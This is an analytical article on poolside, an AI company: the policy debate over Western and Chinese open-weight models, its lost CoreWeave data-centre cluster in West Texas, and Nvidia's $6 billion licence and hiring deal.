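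If the distillation accusations are true, Chinese labs' low prices partly reflect research that American labs paid for, and Chinese progress might slow if the American labs could prevent distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both published posts on defences against it in the autumn. But distillation doesn't make a model more dangerous to run. The risk to an American company that builds on Kimi is that the US government might forbid its use, and a Western alternative would remove that risk. Poolside could make this argument without showing that anything is wrong with the Chinese models.

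Much of the American technology industry opposes restrictions on open models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia published on 24 July 2026, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a widely used technique and says targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. The letter never mentions China, but a ban on Chinese models would be hard to reconcile with it. Mozilla, whose technology chief uses Kimi, signed it.

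The published copy of the letter has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs also signed, despite the letter's title. Poolside, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. The list may have grown later, because Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said a week later that almost every big name in the field had signed the open-weights letters, "with one notable exception". Poolside's absence from the published copy is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, especially as the letter's argument is close to Warner's.

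### Objections to the idea of a race

Graylin argues that the United States and China are not in a race because they do not share a goal. American labs are trying to reach artificial general intelligence first, while China mainly wants "good enough" AI throughout its industry, with a target of about 70% adoption within four or five years. His best evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, to protect its own chipmakers. A government desperate to reach general intelligence first would probably have bought them. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026), a South China Morning Post column, also describes a Chinese strategy of cheap models for mass adoption.

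Graylin also called the claim that the United States can't slow down because China won't "complete BS". He said China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does, with checks before release and liability for labs whose models cause harm. This is a good reply to people who think China has no rules, but it is less convincing as evidence that China would slow down, since a government can censor a model's answers and still want the next model to be as capable as possible.

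Warner said Chinese models were within 2 or 3 per cent of American ones on benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the spending. The benchmark gap was about that size for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench in July, but it was much larger on harder tests in December, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29.3%.

His objection weakens the case for having the world's best model more than it weakens Warner's case for a usable alternative. If adoption matters more than having the most advanced model, cheap models that anyone can run become more important, and Poolside said much the same in its press release. Graylin's account also weakens the idea that China planned its lead in open models as a move against the West. He said the government at first reprimanded DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, then changed its mind after the world responded well. An article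 in the state-run Global Times, *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), even reported that Chinese analysts welcomed the American turn to open weights represented by Nvidia's poolside licence.

### The safety objection

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block some users or withdraw the model, as the US government made Anthropic do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also leak or fail. Access to capable models does help defenders, but it helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as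 it may be with biological weapons.

Warner has said little about such risks. In 2024 he told Penn State's interviewer that "The Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one", but gave no argument for ruling it out. He took two other dangers seriously, drastic changes to people's jobs and automated accounts that spread hostility on social media. Graylin, who is not an alarmist, put the chance of a Terminator scenario above zero, but he worried more about hackers and terrorists.

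Kant was more cautious than Warner when discussing the subject in 2026. He distinguished misuse from doomsday scenarios, and said no one knows whether the latter will happen. He opposed any restriction on open models at their current level of ability, and pointed out that people had been warning about misuse since GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. But he agreed that there has to be a point at which he would change his mind, and suggested that developers might then release some versions and restrict others. The GPT-2 example doesn't help much in finding that point, because a false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about the risks of a strong one.

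Shawn Wang (swyx), one of the podcast's hosts, answered that it is better to start with too much caution and relax it later, since a release can't be undone. The hosts then raised the problem that a lab which holds back alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. This point came from the hosts, although the episode notes list the failure of unilateral safety as a topic, which makes it look like Kant's view. Kant replied that countries should agree on particular capabilities to limit and avoid blanket rules about whether models can be open.

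He mainly feared that regulation would leave only two or three companies able to build these models. He compared such regulation to the ban on cigarette advertising, which he supported but said had protected the big tobacco companies from new competitors. He admitted that the point was self-serving. The comparison also weakens his argument, since a rule can entrench large companies and still be worth having. Lawmakers could limit this effect by applying strict rules only to the most capable models.

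Laguna itself probably added little risk, because a much stronger Chinese model was available to download within a week. That reasoning applies only while Western open models trail Chinese ones. If poolside or another Western company released the world's strongest open-weight model, it could no longer say that the same abilities were already public.

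## Chips, money and the Nvidia deal

Warner thinks energy, chips and models decide who can compete at the frontier. In October 2025 poolside tried to secure energy and chips. The attempt is a fair test of whether a small Western company can do what he says the West needs.

### Project Horizon

On 15 October 2025 Warner and Kant announced Project Horizon, a plan for a two-gigawatt data centre campus in West Texas. Their partner was CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave (2025) said it would supply poolside with a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300 chips, and would separately become the main tenant of the campus's first phase. The chips were to start coming online that December, but the campus still had to be built.

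The campus would cover 568 acres and grow in eight phases of 250 megawatts, according to the founders' post, as quoted by the American Public Power Association. CoreWeave would lease the first phase for 15 years, with another 500 megawatts reserved for expansion. The site is in the Permian Basin, the busiest oil field in the United States, and poolside planned to generate power there from local gas, with a grid connection and batteries as backup. Factories would build the data halls in two-megawatt modules, each usable as soon as it was connected, so that poolside could add chips month after month.

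Warner and Kant justified all this as a way to get "long-term control over power, cost, and scale". Poolside wrote on its blog, as quoted in Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025), "If you don't control your infrastructure, you don't control your destiny". But CoreWeave was going to fill the first phase with its own chips, so even if the plan had worked, poolside would have controlled the land and the power but still depended on another company for computing.

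The quoted parts of the founders' post do not mention China or national capacity. Warner and Kant were arguing for poolside's independence from its suppliers, a commercial aim that any AI company might share. Air Street, an investor in poolside, made the case for national capacity. Air Street Press' *Compute, power, intelligence* called AI infrastructure "a lever of national strategy" and treated independent computing power as a matter of technological sovereignty.

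### How poolside lost the chips

By April 2026, poolside's deal with CoreWeave and a $2 billion funding round had both fallen through. The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* cited five people who said the companies ended their contract because poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline. CoreWeave told the newspaper that each company had chosen a different path for "strategic and timing reasons". In a later letter to investors, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, poolside said that at the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for the cluster, which was due in January. "We didn’t close it in time, and we lost the cluster", it wrote.

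The accounts are compatible. CoreWeave was supplying the chips, so the deadline that poolside missed may well have been a deadline to pay for them. The Next Web reported earlier that the round collapsed in April because CoreWeave withdrew, but April is when the news came out, and the partnership had begun to falter months before. Most likely the money came too slowly, poolside lost the chips, and investors then had even less reason to invest.

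In late October 2025, poolside already had more than $1 billion in commitments, about $700 million of it from existing investors, according to The American Bazaar, citing a Bloomberg report. Nvidia planned to invest $500 million, rising to $1 billion if poolside met its fundraising targets. The Financial Times' sources said potential investors doubted that poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Poolside needed these investors' money to get the chips, and could hardly show that it could train such models without them.

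Reports of the round give poolside's valuation as either $12 billion or $14 billion. Bloomberg's $12 billion figure excluded the $2 billion that poolside wanted to raise, and the $14 billion figure almost certainly includes it.

Poolside looked for ways to save Horizon. It talked to Google about backing 400 megawatts of the campus, but those talks were no longer active by April. It also split into two companies, one for infrastructure and one for models, because the two businesses attract different investors. According to the Financial Times, it hoped that releasing a model by the end of April would revive talks with Nvidia and venture capital firms. The first Laguna release came on 28 April.

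The founders had scaled back their ambitions by then. Kant told Latent Space that poolside stated on its early website that it aimed to be the first company to reach artificial general intelligence. In April 2026 he and Warner were betting that second-tier models would have a profitable market.

### What 40,000 chips would have changed

Without the cluster, poolside trained Laguna S 2.1 on about 4,000 H200 chips in under four weeks. The lost cluster had ten times as many chips, and they were newer and faster. Even at the H200's speed, 40,000 chips could in principle have done the same work in under three days (4,000 × 28 ÷ 40,000 = 2.8).

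Poolside wanted the cluster for much bigger models. When the CoreWeave deal was announced, Kant spoke of training "multi-trillion parameter models", at least 17 times the size of Laguna S 2.1. In the letter, poolside claimed that it could have built a model to rival the frontier with only 10,000 to 20,000 GB300 chips. Nobody can test that claim now. Laguna makes it easier to believe than it was in 2025, when poolside had no public model, but a good small model is only modest evidence that the same team could build a large one that rivals the frontier.

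Poolside also told investors that next year's frontier would require a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude" larger. Based on its figure of 10,000 to 20,000 chips, that means well over 100,000. It said money was no longer the only limit, because data centre space and computing contracts were also scarce. If that is right, winning the cluster would have met poolside's needs for perhaps a year before it had to find a far bigger one. Warner had described this need for ever larger clusters in 2024, when he counted poolside among the few companies able to keep up.

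### The deal with Nvidia

The newsletter Newcomer reported the Nvidia deal on 20 August 2026 from the letter to investors, and Bloomberg and The Information then confirmed it, according to Forkast. The main terms were:

- Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, poolside's software for building models.
- It offers jobs to 109 poolside employees who worked on Laguna.
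- It invests $1 billion in poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money.
- Poolside's three founders stay.

Nvidia's investment matches the most it had discussed putting into poolside's failed round, at the same valuation. Nvidia was willing to invest on those terms only alongside a deal that could move most of the people who built poolside's models to Nvidia.

The Model Factory automates much of the work of developing a model. Researchers use it to prepare data, launch training runs and compare the results, and AI agents increasingly do parts of this work. It keeps a fixed record of the data and code behind each run, so researchers can repeat an experiment and see what changed the result. Fewer than 70 researchers ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month with it, according to Latent Space, and poolside cut the time it took to produce a new model from six months to between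 five and eight weeks.

It is unclear whether that is worth $6 billion. The Next Web noted that Nvidia had not explained the price, and that Amir Efrati of The Information could not see why the fee was so large. The staff may be part of the reason, because software like this is worth much more to a buyer who also gets the people who know how to use it. Kant had said in July that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on the model, so Nvidia's 109 offers cover nearly all of them.

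Poolside's investors did very well. The company had raised $626 million by June 2025, and the licence fee alone is almost ten times that. The Next Web reported that poolside intended to distribute the $6 billion to investors by the end of 2027. Hemmadi (2026), however, described a payout of $76.20 a share as "some" of the Nvidia money. If the whole fee goes to investors, the deal leaves poolside with Nvidia's $1 billion to spend, half of what it once needed for a single cluster.

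### Why poolside denied that this was an acquisition

Poolside told its investors that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (the purchase of a company mainly for its staff). That is accurate as a description of the legal terms. Nvidia is paying $1 billion for less than 8% of poolside, which keeps its software and can license it to others, even Nvidia's competitors, unless the contract has unreported limits. Poolside's founders are also staying, unlike the founder and president of the chip start-up Groq, who both left for Nvidia when the two companies made a $20 billion agreement in December 2025.

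In practice the deal still looks a lot like an acquihire. If most of the 109 accept, poolside will own a system for building models and have few people left to build them. After Groq made a similar deal with Nvidia, investors valued what remained of the company at $3.5 billion in August 2026, a fraction of what Nvidia had paid for its technology and staff. Poolside's $12 billion valuation is surprisingly high by comparison, and it may include the licence fee that poolside plans to pay out.

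Critics object that deals like this avoid merger review. In the United States, a company normally has to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing a large acquisition. A non-exclusive licence usually falls outside that rule, because the seller keeps the right to use the technology and license it to others. Hiring a company's engineers does not count as buying the company either. Kwon (2026), in the Korean news report *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, wrote that the poolside deal could revive criticism in the US Congress that Nvidia uses such arrangements to avoid review.

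Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that build large models, and it now competes with several of them, as Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) pointed out. An antitrust review could have examined that overlap. None of this proves that avoiding review was the motive. Nvidia also buys companies outright, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* lists two recent cases, the software companies SchedMD and Kumo AI. Whatever the motive, no antitrust authority had to approve the poolside deal as a merger before it went ahead.

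### What remains of poolside

The founders told investors they were "not ready to share the updated vision". The letter gives the founders' joint view, so it doesn't show whether Warner's opinion of the deal differs from Kant's. They expect open models to turn human-level ability into a cheap commodity, and software and accounting into low-margin businesses. They see more commercial value in problems such as curing cancer, where even a very intelligent system would have to run real-world experiments.

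This is a big change for Warner, who in 2024 ranked software above every other use of AI. It is also in tension with his statement, a month before the deal, that the West needs open-weight models it can trust. Both views can be true, but if coding models are about to become a low-margin commodity, a small company has little commercial reason to keep training them, however much the West needs them. Kant had already admitted to Latent Space that how to build a business on open models was a "big open-ended question".

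Horizon has continued under the infrastructure company on a smaller scale. On 17 August 2026, days before the Nvidia news, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) appointed a chief financial officer and described Horizon as a 400-megawatt data centre. That is a fifth of the capacity originally planned and the same capacity that poolside had asked Google to back. The Next Web reported a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts that month, which may be a target for a later stage.

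In October the local groundwater authority approved two drilling permits for the project, according to the Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026). Warner and Kant had said air cooling would avoid the water problems of desert data centres, though the wells could be for uses other than cooling. The permits show that work on the site was still continuing two months after the Nvidia deal, but not whether poolside will train models there.

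The reported terms do not break down the 109 job offers by country, so they leave open what will happen to poolside's team in Paris.

### Does the deal help Western open-weight models?

Nvidia wants to build one of the world's most capable open-weight models, able to compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gear Live. The poolside engineers who accept its offers will work on its Nemotron models. The two companies are a good fit because poolside had a fast way of building models but too few chips, while Nvidia makes the chips but had released a larger model that scored well below Laguna at coding. Nvidia can also afford to give models away, because anyone who runs them needs hardware and it can design them to run best on its own chips.

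If the West only needs a strong open-weight model from a friendly country, the deal probably makes one more likely. This was still a prediction in early December 2026, since the leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

The less encouraging reading is that independent Western builders cannot last without a tech giant's money. Poolside is good evidence for this because its technology worked. Its team of about a hundred people built the West's most capable open-weight coding model of July 2026 and still concluded that it could not keep up alone. PYMNTS reported that poolside told investors it could not get enough Nvidia hardware even to keep competing in open-source models. The chip shortage therefore threatened both its hopes of reaching the frontier and its more modest aim of building a usable alternative.

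One company's failure does not settle the matter, and poolside came close to a different outcome. If it had closed the round in six weeks, it might have trained a much stronger model and used it to raise more money. Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines all kept releasing open-weight models that autumn without selling themselves to a larger company. But Mistral and Thinking Machines still have ties to Nvidia. Kwon reported that both belong to the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia set up in March to share data, expertise and computing for open models.

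Both readings can be right, because Nvidia's money may well give the West better open-weight models while leaving fewer companies able to make them. That would satisfy much of what Warner asked for in July, but it would satisfy Kant less. He told Latent Space the same month that he would rather live in a world with 100 model companies than one with five, even if poolside were one of the five.
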